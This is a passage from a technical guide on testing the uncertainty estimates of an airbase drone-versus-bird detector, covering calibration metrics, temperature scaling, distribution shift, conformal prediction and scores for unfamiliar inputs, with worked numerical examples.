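Suppose the five members give 0.7, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Two favour "drone" and two favour "bird", but the epistemic part is only 0.09 bit. Even if many members' scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, as they might be under complete ignorance, the epistemic part would be only about 0.28 bit. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) questioned the entropy split for similar reasons. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split based on variance, which avoids some of the formal objections but, for the five scores above, raises the epistemic share only from 9% to 13%.

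Mucsányi and colleagues raised a more practical objection. They applied the split to 12 methods on ImageNet and ranked the images by each part. For every method, the two rankings had a correlation of at least 0.78, where 1 means the same order. If both parts rise and fall together, a tester can hardly use them to decide whether to buy a lens or order more flights. Some correlation was unavoidable because ambiguous images were also rarer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this explained a correlation of at most 0.45.

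Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reply that a high correlation does not prove that the split has failed. They took 10,000 pictures, each labelled by about fifty people, and used the spread of labels to represent the true ambiguity. On these pictures, the true aleatoric and epistemic parts themselves had a correlation of 0.87. But the results also give little support to the split. On two other datasets where the true parts clearly differed, the best combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate.

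Other critics doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are fixed properties. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that what counts as epistemic depends on the modelling assumptions. At the airbase, a smudge is irreducibly ambiguous to a detector that uses one image, but perhaps not to one that also uses radar. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes starting from the decision to be made and asking how much new data would improve it.

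Other work tries to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty more cleanly. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives each its own parameters and reports that only epistemic uncertainty was higher for wrong answers, though it tested text models. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest pairing two specialised measures. When they paired an ordinary model's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance, the two had a correlation of only 0.15.

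On this evidence, the split can suggest where to look but should not be a pass mark in a contract. Testers can check the split on the drone images in two ways. The aleatoric part should be higher for images on which the expert labellers disagreed. The epistemic part should fall for fixed-wing drones after the developer adds flights of them. If neither happens, the testers should use only the total uncertainty.

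### Boxes as well as labels

A detector that marks objects with boxes can be wrong about what an object is and where it is, so it needs one uncertainty for the label and another for the box's position and size. The usual measure of a box's accuracy is the area of its overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a box 6 pixels square is 2 pixels too far to the left, this figure is 24/48, or 0.5. For a box 60 pixels square, the same error gives 0.94. A position error that hardly matters for a nearby drone can therefore make the detection of a distant one count as a miss.

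Ensembles need an extra step because their members may detect different numbers of objects. The software has to match overlapping boxes and apply a rule for any member that has no box there. If four members detect a drone with a score of 0.9 each and the fifth detects nothing, averaging the four scores gives 0.9, while counting the fifth as zero gives 0.72. The developer should state which rule the software uses, and the testers should use the same one.

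A last-layer approximation is also more complicated if the detector computes labels and boxes in separate final layers. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) notes that the hard part of the Laplace approximation is computing the curvature of the training error with respect to the parameters, and that engineers use simplified versions to reduce the computation.

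No method gives an uncertainty for a drone that the detector did not mark. Lowering the threshold for keeping a box would recover some of these drones as low-scoring detections. Only test flights with known drones can show how many remain undetected.

### Numbers and tracks

Some models predict a number, such as a drone's distance. Each ensemble member can then output an estimate μₘ and a variance σₘ², the square of the standard deviation that it expects from noise. With *M* members and an average estimate μ̄, the total variance again has two parts:

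total = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. Suppose five members estimate 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050 and 1,100 metres, each with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The aleatoric variance is 2,500, the epistemic variance is 5,000, and the total standard deviation is about 87 metres. The aleatoric figure can be too high because the usual training method gives less weight to examples with a large predicted variance. Training can then leave errors on poorly learned cases uncorrected, and those errors are counted as noise.

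The spread between members also misses any error they share. If they all learned from large drones, they might all place a small drone 200 metres too far away, and the spread would not change. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 methods on tables of real inputs with artificial answers, so the true uncertainty was known. SNGP was one of the two methods whose estimates came closest to it, and most of the others missed this kind of shared error. It is unknown whether the ranking holds for images.

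A tracker combines outputs over time, and its uncertainty goes wrong if it treats successive images as independent. Suppose ten images of one object each give "drone" a score of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Starting from even odds, a tracker that multiplied these odds would reach about a million to one. But if the ten images show the same gull in the same light, they contain little more information than one. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the average of *n* images is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

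n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten images and a correlation of 0.8, the result is about 1.2. As a rough correction, raising the odds to the power of 1.2 instead of 10 gives a probability of 0.84.

The two parts of the variance matter in operational uses such as tracking. If the tracker averages 25 distance estimates and treats their errors as independent, the standard deviation falls from 87 metres to 17. But the error from what the model has not learned about this drone usually stays the same from one image to the next. If only the noise averages out, the standard deviation falls to about 71 metres. Haze and other lasting conditions can also make the noise correlated between images, so even 71 metres may be too low.

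Developers can preserve much of this correlation by running a separate track for each ensemble member and comparing the results at the end. Testers should then count each track as one output when they compare its score with the truth.

### Choosing a method

| What the testers or developer can use | Computing budget in operation | Purpose | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | One run | Deciding which familiar images a person should check | Softmax score |
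| Parameters and training data | Little more than one run | More accurate confidence scores without retraining | Laplace approximation of the last layer |
| A model that still has its dropout layers | About 20 runs, or stored images only | A rough estimate of spread when no ensemble is available | Monte Carlo dropout |
| Training data and settings | Five runs and five times the memory, or stored images only | Finding gaps in the training data and recognising unfamiliar inputs | Deep ensemble |
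| A developer who will change the training | About one run | Recognising unfamiliar inputs on a small computer | Distance-aware network, after tests with both new objects and degraded images |
| A developer who will change the training | One run | Only where it beats the softmax score on the testers' own data | Evidential network |

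## Checking whether the stated confidence is right

Whichever method produces the drone detector's confidence scores, testers can judge the scores only by comparing the outputs with known answers. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all outputs with a given score, the share of correct ones equals that score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as:

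P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the right answer and P̂ is the confidence score. Calibration is a property of groups of outputs. A single alarm with a score of 0.7 is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 0.7 was the correct score.

This definition pools all outputs with the same score, whether the model chose "drone" or "bird", so scores that are too high for "drone" outputs and too low for "bird" outputs can cancel out. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) distinguishes this form from class-wise calibration, which requires the scores to be right for each class separately. The guards act on alarms, so the testers should also check the "drone" outputs separately.

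### Drawing a reliability diagram

Few outputs have exactly the same score, so testers group outputs with similar scores into bins. For each bin they compute the mean score and the share of correct outputs. A reliability diagram plots the mean score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. The points of a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

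Suppose the testers have 1,000 outputs, each from a separate drone approach or bird sighting:

| Mean score | Outputs | Share correct | 95% interval | Score is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% | 0.05 too high |
| 0.80 | 300 | 75% | 70% to 80% | 0.05 too high |
| 0.60 | 200 | 62% | 55% to 68% | 0.02 too low |

The detector is clearly overconfident at 0.95, because 95% lies well outside the interval. The evidence at 0.80 is borderline, and the gap at 0.60 could easily be chance. Error bars on the diagram show these differences. Lane also recommends placing each point at the bin's mean score, because the midpoint is misleading when most scores lie near one end. The diagram does not show how many outputs each bin contains, so the testers should print the counts beside it.

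### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin *k* and N is the total. For the table above:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.044

The scores are off by 4.4 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low, so testers should also report the signed gap, the mean score minus the overall accuracy. Here it is 0.835 − 0.799 = +0.036, so the detector is overconfident on balance. For the Air Force's target-recognition program, the signed gap would be about +0.65.

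ECE depends on the choice of bins. If the testers merge the two lower bins, the underconfidence at 0.60 offsets some of the overconfidence at 0.80, and ECE falls from 0.044 to 0.036 with no change in the detector. Merging bins can never raise ECE, so a developer who wants a low ECE has a reason to use a few wide bins. The test plan should fix the bins in advance.

Small samples push ECE up. Even in a perfectly calibrated model, chance makes the share of correct outputs in each bin differ from the score, and ECE counts every difference as an error. Suppose such a model's scores are spread evenly over ten bins from 0.5 to 1. Its ECE would average about 0.07 with 200 outputs and about 0.02 with 2,000. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 200 outputs would usually fail a requirement for an ECE below 0.05.

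Errors can also cancel between conditions, as they did for the day and dusk outputs scored 0.9 in the earlier example. The same can happen at every score, as in this invented set of 1,000 outputs:

| Score | Day outputs | Correct by day | Night outputs | Correct at night | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 600 | 96% | 200 | 72% | 90% |
| 0.70 | 100 | 82% | 100 | 58% | 70% |

The overall ECE is zero, but the detector is underconfident by day, with an ECE of 0.07, and overconfident at night, with an ECE of 0.16. The guards would get inflated scores in the dark, when they are least able to check an alarm by eye. Separate reliability diagrams for day and night would reveal the problem. Lane describes a variant, the grouping diagram, that splits each bin into the two groups of inputs whose accuracy differs most. It could help testers find a condition that nobody recorded, but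 it needs data on the inputs as well as the scores.

### Why testers also need a proper scoring rule

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sightings are drones, and a model gives every sighting a drone probability of 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot help the guards tell drones from other objects. A second model gives a probability of 0.95 to 100 sightings, of which 85 are drones, and 0.05 to the other 900, of which 15 are drones. Its ECE is worse than the first model's, but it is far more useful because its scores separate most of the drones from the other sightings.

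The Brier score and log loss rank the two models correctly:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

log loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln(probability given to the right answer)

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of a drone, and yᵢ is 1 for a drone and 0 for a bird. Lower is better for both scores.

| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.030 | 0.14 |

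Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. If the true probability of a drone is *q* and the model states *p*, the expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's stated confidence, p, affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. For a clear picture with q = 0.99, a vague answer of 0.1 adds 0.79 to the expected score. ECE does not penalise that vagueness because it compares only averages over groups of outputs.

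*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) describes the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of drones and birds, and is 0.09 here. Resolution measures how well the scores separate drones from birds, and reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. The constant model scores 0.09 − 0 + 0 = 0.09. The other model scores 0.09 − 0.0625 + 0.002 = 0.0295, because telling drones and birds apart improves its score far more than its small calibration error worsens it.

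A good Brier score therefore does not prove calibration, and testers need both kinds of measure. Each proper rule also has a weakness. A few confident mistakes can dominate log loss. A drone assigned a 0.001 probability of being a drone adds 6.9 to the sum, while a correct answer at 0.95 adds 0.05. The Brier score is insensitive to rare events. If one sighting in 1,000 were a drone, a model that assigned every sighting a drone probability of zero would have a Brier score of only 0.001, so testers should report the detection rate alongside the score.

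### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often correct overconfident scores without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide all the raw scores by one number, *T*, before the softmax function converts them to probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

They choose the temperature *T* that gives the lowest log loss on labelled data the model was not trained on. With raw scores of 3.2 for "drone" and 1.0 for "bird", the softmax score for "drone" was 0.90. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the raw scores and lowers the softmax score to 0.75. A temperature below 1 would raise it above 0.90. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

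The detection rate can change, however. Under the example contract, only alarms with a score of at least 0.9 count towards the requirement to detect 90% of approaches. After scaling with a temperature of 2, an alarm needs a raw gap of 4.4 instead of 2.2 to reach that score. Testers should therefore measure the detection rate after scaling.

Guo and colleagues made the method popular. They trained networks on ten image and text datasets and measured ECE with 15 bins of equal width. The values were usually between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 16.5%. Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE to 1.3%. It also cut ECE from 9.2% to 1.9% for a network that identified 200 species of birds. A more flexible correction with thousands of parameters overfitted the bird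 data and raised ECE to 21.1%.

These results assume that the data for fitting *T* and the data for testing come from the same conditions. A single temperature also cannot correct errors in opposite directions. In the day-and-night example, the pooled scores are already right, so the best single *T* is 1 and the night scores stay inflated. If the software can detect darkness through a light meter, the developer can fit a separate temperature for night. A night temperature of about 2.35 would change scores of 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.72 and 0.59, close to the observed 72% and 58%. But then none of these night alarms would reach 0.9, and the detector would fail the contract's detection requirement at night. The correction reveals this weakness, but only a better model or camera can remove it.

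Guards may also want to know how likely it is that a patch of sky is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors do not output this probability, so engineers have nothing to rescale. The paper used the confidence scores of two detectors as a substitute. For regions of one size, ECE was 0.99 before correction, 0.54 after temperature scaling, and 0.002 after Platt scaling, which uses a constant as well as a multiplier. When the region size changed, calibration was about as bad as before correction.

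### When the conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether good calibration survives distribution shift. They damaged the test images of two standard datasets in 16 ways, such as blurring them, at five levels of intensity. The table gives the ECE on CIFAR-10 across all the damaged versions:

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
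| Single model with temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten models | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling did best where the damage affected calibration least, and ensembles did best elsewhere. In a separate test on advertising data, temperature scaling gave a slightly worse median expected calibration error (ECE) than no correction. The researchers concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

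*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three recent image models were underconfident on ImageNet, unlike the overconfident models in these early studies. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. As damage to the images increased, the recent models' uncorrected ECE fell because their accuracy dropped towards their low confidence scores. Correcting the scores in advance removed that initial gap between accuracy and confidence. For another of the models, EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of damage.

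The drone detector's stated confidence may not be this cautious. When Hekler and colleagues adapted models to medical images, calibration error again rose as accuracy fell, even for recent designs. They think the recent models were robust on ImageNet largely because they had been trained extensively on similar pictures. A detector adapted to 50,000 images of drones and birds is probably closer to the medical case.

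Results were worse for aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 existing image models, most of them pretrained on satellite or ordinary photographs, by training a simple final layer for each task. On clear images from four datasets, ECE averaged between 0.03 and 0.04. Under the heaviest simulated cloud, it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, and average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Models' calibration rankings on clear images barely predicted their rankings under cloud, so a buyer would learn little from clear-weather tests about which model is best calibrated in bad weather.

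Neither temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, nor ensembles solved the problem. The ensemble result seems to conflict with other evidence in favour of ensembles, possibly because the five members of each ensemble shared the same pretrained network and differed only in the final layer. The clouds were artificial, so the exact figures may not hold for real weather.

In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under real shifts, such as new hospital scanners and new locations. Ensembles of three separate models were better calibrated than single models on both familiar and shifted data. On shifted data, correcting each member before averaging their outputs worked best. For single models, adding unrelated pictures of textures, equal to about 10% of the recalibration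 data, gave the best results under shift. This often worsened calibration on familiar images, and it did not help ensembles.

Studies also find that the calibration of object detectors varies with weather and design. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the ECE of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The faster YOLO detectors stayed better calibrated, while DETR, which uses a transformer network, had the largest errors. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors in new settings, notes that calibration can also differ by class, object size or part of the image. A detector that is well calibrated for large drones could therefore be overconfident about small ones.

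A detector can be well calibrated in bad weather and still detect objects poorly. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes work by Kuzucu and colleagues on foggy street scenes. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each confidence score using a step function that never decreases and is fitted to the data. This improved calibration, but fog still made the positions of the bounding boxes less accurate. According to the same review, correcting scores on familiar data gives no guarantee about the share of objects a detector will miss in new conditions.

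Some methods try to correct scores for a known shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports that models trained on photographs had an ECE above 55% on sketches, and that its method often brought this below 15%. With an average error of about that size, guards would still not know whether a score of 0.9 meant 90% or 75%. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given image stays the same, which would not hold for drones disguised as gulls.

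### A test procedure

The developer should fit the temperature on flights that the model was not trained on and that resemble the expected mix of conditions. Fitting a single number does not take thousands of examples, but the examples should come from many flights. The developer must not use the independent test dataset for fitting. If the testers darken or blur images to simulate other conditions, they should also exclude altered copies of the fitting images from the test, as Hekler and colleagues did.

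The developer then freezes the temperature and delivers it with the numbered version of the model. The testers run that version on the airfield computer and count one output per approach or bird sighting, such as the score that triggers the alarm. They should assess only the alarms that the guards would receive at the chosen threshold and exclude boxes the software would discard.

Before seeing any results, the testers list the conditions to report separately. For the airbase, these would include each light level, rain, snow, each range band and each drone type. At least one condition should be missing from the training data, such as fixed-wing drones at dusk. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (TAID Working Group, 2025), the European Defence Agency paper, names calibration as a metric and lists performance on slightly different data separately. The studies of shift suggest that testers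 should also measure calibration on the different data.

For each condition, the report should give the reliability table, the ECE and its bins, the signed gap, the Brier score, the log loss and the detection rate. It should also state the formula for the Brier score, because the version in Lehmann and colleagues adds the squared errors for every possible answer, which doubles the score when there are only two possible answers.

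Testers can use bootstrapping to put an interval around the ECE. They draw 1,000 outputs at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They then recompute the ECE. After they repeat this a few thousand times, the interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results. For the ECE of 0.044, it runs from about 0.025 to 0.07. If one flight supplies several outputs, they should draw whole flights rather than individual outputs.

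Bootstrapping does not remove the upward bias in small samples, so testers also need to know what ECE chance alone would produce. Lane describes consistency resampling, in which testers keep the scores but simulate the right and wrong answers. They assume that each score is the true probability of a correct answer, so an output with a score of 0.8 counts as correct in 80% of the simulations. With the bins in the example, a perfectly calibrated detector would have an average ECE of about 0.015 and would exceed 0.027 only one time in 20. The observed 0.044 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

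With enough outputs, however, a test of this kind will find a statistically significant error in any real model. The decision should depend on whether the error is large enough to mislead the guards. Darling and colleagues propose calibration measures as possible pass-or-fail criteria for drone detectors, but do not specify how uncertain an output must be before a system raises an alert or refuses to decide. For the airbase, the share of high-scoring alarms that are correct is a better contractual limit than ECE, because it concerns the alarms the guards will act on and does not depend on the choice of bins.

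If the detector passes by day but is overconfident in snow, the base can hide the score in snow or tell the guards not to rely on it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that recalibration is difficult without labels from the new conditions, so the team needs labelled snow flights to correct the score. It can fit a calibration temperature for snow on half of these flights and test it on the other half. When the developer retrains the detector, the team has to fit and test the temperature again.

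## Bounding errors and recognising unfamiliar inputs

Temperature scaling can make the drone detector's scores more accurate, but it does not guarantee how often the detector will be right. Split conformal prediction gives such a guarantee, as long as the inputs in use resemble the examples used to calibrate it. The detector also needs a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs and a rule for passing doubtful cases to the guards.

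### How split conformal prediction works

The method replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, such as "drone" or "drone or bird". It guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer, which is the set coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe four steps that work with any trained model:

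1. The team sets aside *n* labelled examples that the developer did not use for training.
2. For each example, the software computes a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the softmax score of the right label.
3. The software sorts these scores and takes the *k*-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the permitted share of misses, and the brackets mean rounding up.
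4. For a new input, the software computes the nonconformity score of every possible label and outputs all the labels whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the team has 500 examples, each from a separate drone approach or bird sighting, and wants a set coverage of 90%. Then 501 × 0.9 = 450.9, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score is 0.70, every label with a softmax score of at least 0.30 goes into the set:

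| Softmax score for "drone" | Softmax score for "bird" | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Drone |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | Drone or bird |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Bird |

A more accurate detector might have a threshold of 0.40, so a label would need a softmax score of at least 0.60 to be included. An image with scores of 0.55 and 0.45 would then get an empty set. The software needs a rule for this case, such as adding the higher-scoring label or alerting a guard.

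### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but five hundred frames from two flights are not.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the proof, which needs only a short ranking argument. Adding the score that the new input's right label would get to the 500 calibration scores makes 501 scores. If all 501 are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501. The set contains the right label exactly when that rank is 451 or lower, which has a probability of 451/501, or just over 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

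The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random scores would give 90% coverage, but the sets would be useless. A detector that output "drone or bird" nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time would meet the target but give the guards no useful information. Testers should therefore report the share of sets with one label, two labels and none.

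The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected. Across calibration sets of 500 examples, the true set coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 451 and 50. Its standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points, so the true coverage will usually lie between about 87% and 92.5%, and nearly half of these calibration sets would give coverage below 90%. With only 50 examples, the standard deviation would be about 4 points.

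Testing the finished system adds further variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of measured coverage for a finite batch of new inputs. With 500 calibration examples and 200 test cases, the standard deviation of measured coverage is about 2.5 points, so a result of 87% would not be a reason to suspect a software fault.

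### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose 30% of the detector's sets contain both "drone" and "bird". These sets always include the right answer, since every sighting in the test is one or the other. If overall set coverage is 90%, then single-label sets that are right make up 60% of all sets. Single-label sets make up 70% of all sets, so only about 86% of them are right. Guards who read "90% guaranteed" as the chance that a "drone"-only alarm is correct would be misled. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for each set size, which would reveal the lower coverage of single-label sets.

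The guarantee does not apply to each class separately either. If 90% of sightings are birds, a detector whose sets always contained "bird" and never "drone" would have 90% set coverage but miss every drone. The guarantee also does not apply to each condition separately. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), Zhou, Fathony and colleagues describe a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given and fails on all the others, which also gives 90% coverage.

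The strongest version would guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input. In general, no method can do this with finite data unless it makes strong assumptions or gives uselessly large sets. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore stresses measuring how far a method falls short of this guarantee. For the airbase, testers can compute the set coverage for each light level, range band and drone type, and report the lowest figure along with the average.

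### Separate thresholds and weighted examples

Class-wise conformal prediction computes separate thresholds from the drone examples and the bird examples. The software includes each label whose score is below that label's threshold. The guarantee then holds separately for real drones and real birds. If only 50 of the 500 examples are drones, however, the coverage for drones has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points because the calibration set for drones is small. A higher target for drones, such as 95%, would also add "drone" to the sets of more birds.

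The same method works for conditions if the software can identify the condition when the image arrives. For example, it could use a light meter reading to select the day, dusk or night threshold. Each group needs at least nine examples for a 90% target, because with eight or fewer, *k* is larger than *n* and the only valid set contains every label. Nine examples in each of the 540 combinations of conditions would require 4,860 approaches, so the team can guarantee set coverage only for a few broad groups.

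Weighted conformal prediction adjusts for a known change in the mix of inputs. The team weights the calibration examples by condition and takes the threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose dusk accounts for 10% of the 500 examples but 50% of sightings in use. Each dusk example then gets a weight of 5, and every other example gets about 0.56. The 500 weighted examples give only about as much precision as 180 equally weighted ones, which raises the standard deviation to roughly 2.2 points.

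### Why opponents and new theatres break it

If a force moves the detector from a temperate airbase to a desert, it has no desert examples to weight. Weighting also fails if an opponent disguises drones as gulls, because it assumes that the correct label for a given image stays the same.

Even without a disguise, an opponent can lower the set coverage by sending mostly the drones that the sets get wrong most often, just as attacks at dusk would lower the detection rate. More generally, *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how the standard method falls short of its target coverage when harder cases become more common than they were in calibration.

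For gradual change, Angelopoulos and Bates give a lower limit:

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σᵢ wᵢεᵢ

Here wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration example *i*, and εᵢ is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If every εᵢ is 0.05 and the weights are equal, the limit falls from 90% to about 80%. Nobody can measure εᵢ for camera images, so testers can't use the formula to certify a detector in a new theatre. The formula does support giving more weight to recent examples when conditions change slowly.

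Recent methods reduce the damage but have limits. Zhou and colleagues take a small labelled dataset from the new conditions, train a second model on part of it to predict where the original model will be wrong, and use the rest to set the threshold. Their motivating case is fraud, where criminals keep changing tactics to avoid detection, much as an opponent would. They report that the method substantially improved set coverage for the harder inputs while keeping the overall guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the conditions that supplied the new labels. If the airbase had 200 labelled winter sightings and used half for the second model, the other 100 would give a standard deviation of about 3 points.

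The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates a model using its own predictions instead of new labels. On standard datasets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The theory assumes that the shift within each class is limited. If a model confidently classified every new drone as a bird, it would be recalibrated on the wrong labels.

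### Defence and aerospace trials

Conformal methods can limit missed objects directly, which suits surveillance better than sets of labels. To keep the expected miss rate on new data to at most α, the team lowers the detector's alarm threshold until the share of misses among n calibration examples is at most α − (1 − α)/n. For a 10% limit and 500 drone approaches, that is 9.82%, which allows 49 misses. This limit too is an average over possible calibration sets, so it does not replace the confidence interval in the example contract.

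Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory tried conformal prediction on satellite pictures and on drone footage of objects floating in water. In *Application of Conformal Prediction to Aerial and Satellite Images*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) tested limits of 30 to 50% on missed objects in the satellite pictures and 10 to 30% in the drone footage. Because some real objects in both datasets had confidence scores close to zero, a detector would have to keep nearly every low-confidence detection to meet a strict limit on misses, and the researchers warn that too many false detections frustrate analysts. They suggest using the method in the procedures for approving models for operational use.

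Researchers at Airbus and French institutions applied conformal prediction to detectors that draw boxes around runways in aerial images. A landing system needs the box to contain the whole runway. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) found that two detectors scored 97 and 98 out of 100 on the usual measure, but less than 2 when a box counted only if it contained the whole runway. They then enlarged the boxes by margins computed from calibration images. With a target of 70%, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway. These figures exceed the target because the method cautiously divides the permitted 30% of errors equally among the four sides. The boxes' sides grew by 11 to 16% on average.

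A landing system would need a far higher target than 70%, and therefore larger boxes. The guarantee also does not cover runways that the detector fails to find. Mukama (2024), in *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions*, lists the same limitation for a related method. At the airbase, a box guarantee would help a camera that has to keep a drone in view, but it would not limit the number of undetected drones.

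*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a third trial, which concerned warnings to test pilots. Two of its four authors work for the US Air Force. The team simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft whose exact properties were uncertain, and used 50 simulated runs that ended in excessive sideways acceleration to set a warning threshold. On new simulated runs, the share of dangerous cases without a warning a quarter of a second in advance stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee would apply to a real aircraft only if its properties were a typical draw from the simulated range.

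Each of the three trials drew its calibration and test cases from the same source, so they show that the method works when its assumption holds. Darling and colleagues propose a stricter standard for certifying drone detectors. Their scale places conformal guarantees at the fourth of five levels of robustness only if the developer has validated them across the operating conditions.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

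Since the guarantee fails on unfamiliar inputs, the detector needs a separate check that flags them. The check scores how unusual each image is, based on the model's outputs, its internal features, or an attempt to reconstruct the image.

The simplest output score is a low softmax score. But softmax uses only the gap between the raw scores, so 3.2 and 1.0 give "drone" the same 0.90 as 0.2 and −2.0. The energy score distinguishes the two pairs:

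energy = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The energy is −3.3 for the first pair of raw scores and −0.3 for the second, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is another output score. Output scores add little work, but they cannot distinguish a kite from a drone when both produce the same raw scores.

Scores from internal features measure how far the image's embedding lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is a common choice:

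D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here *h* is the new embedding, μ is the average embedding of the nearest class, and Σ describes how the training embeddings vary. A difference between *h* and μ counts for more in directions where the training embeddings vary little. The method can fail because a network trained only to separate drones from birds may not capture the features that distinguish a kite from a drone, and so may give the two similar embeddings.

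To compute a reconstruction score, the developer trains a second network to compress familiar images into a few numbers and rebuild the images from those numbers. A large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests that the input is unfamiliar. But some networks also rebuild unfamiliar images well, especially plain images. A score for the whole picture can also miss small objects. A drone of 6 by 6 pixels covers 36 of the million pixels in a typical picture, so even a complete failure to rebuild it would barely change the score. The developer should therefore compute the score on a small crop around each detected object.

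The team can use the conformal method to limit false alarms, whichever score it chooses. It computes the scores of 500 familiar images and, for a limit of 1%, takes the 496th smallest as the threshold. The score of a new familiar image will exceed this threshold at most 1% of the time on average. The calculation uses no unfamiliar images, so it doesn't guarantee how many of those the check will flag.

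### How to test the check

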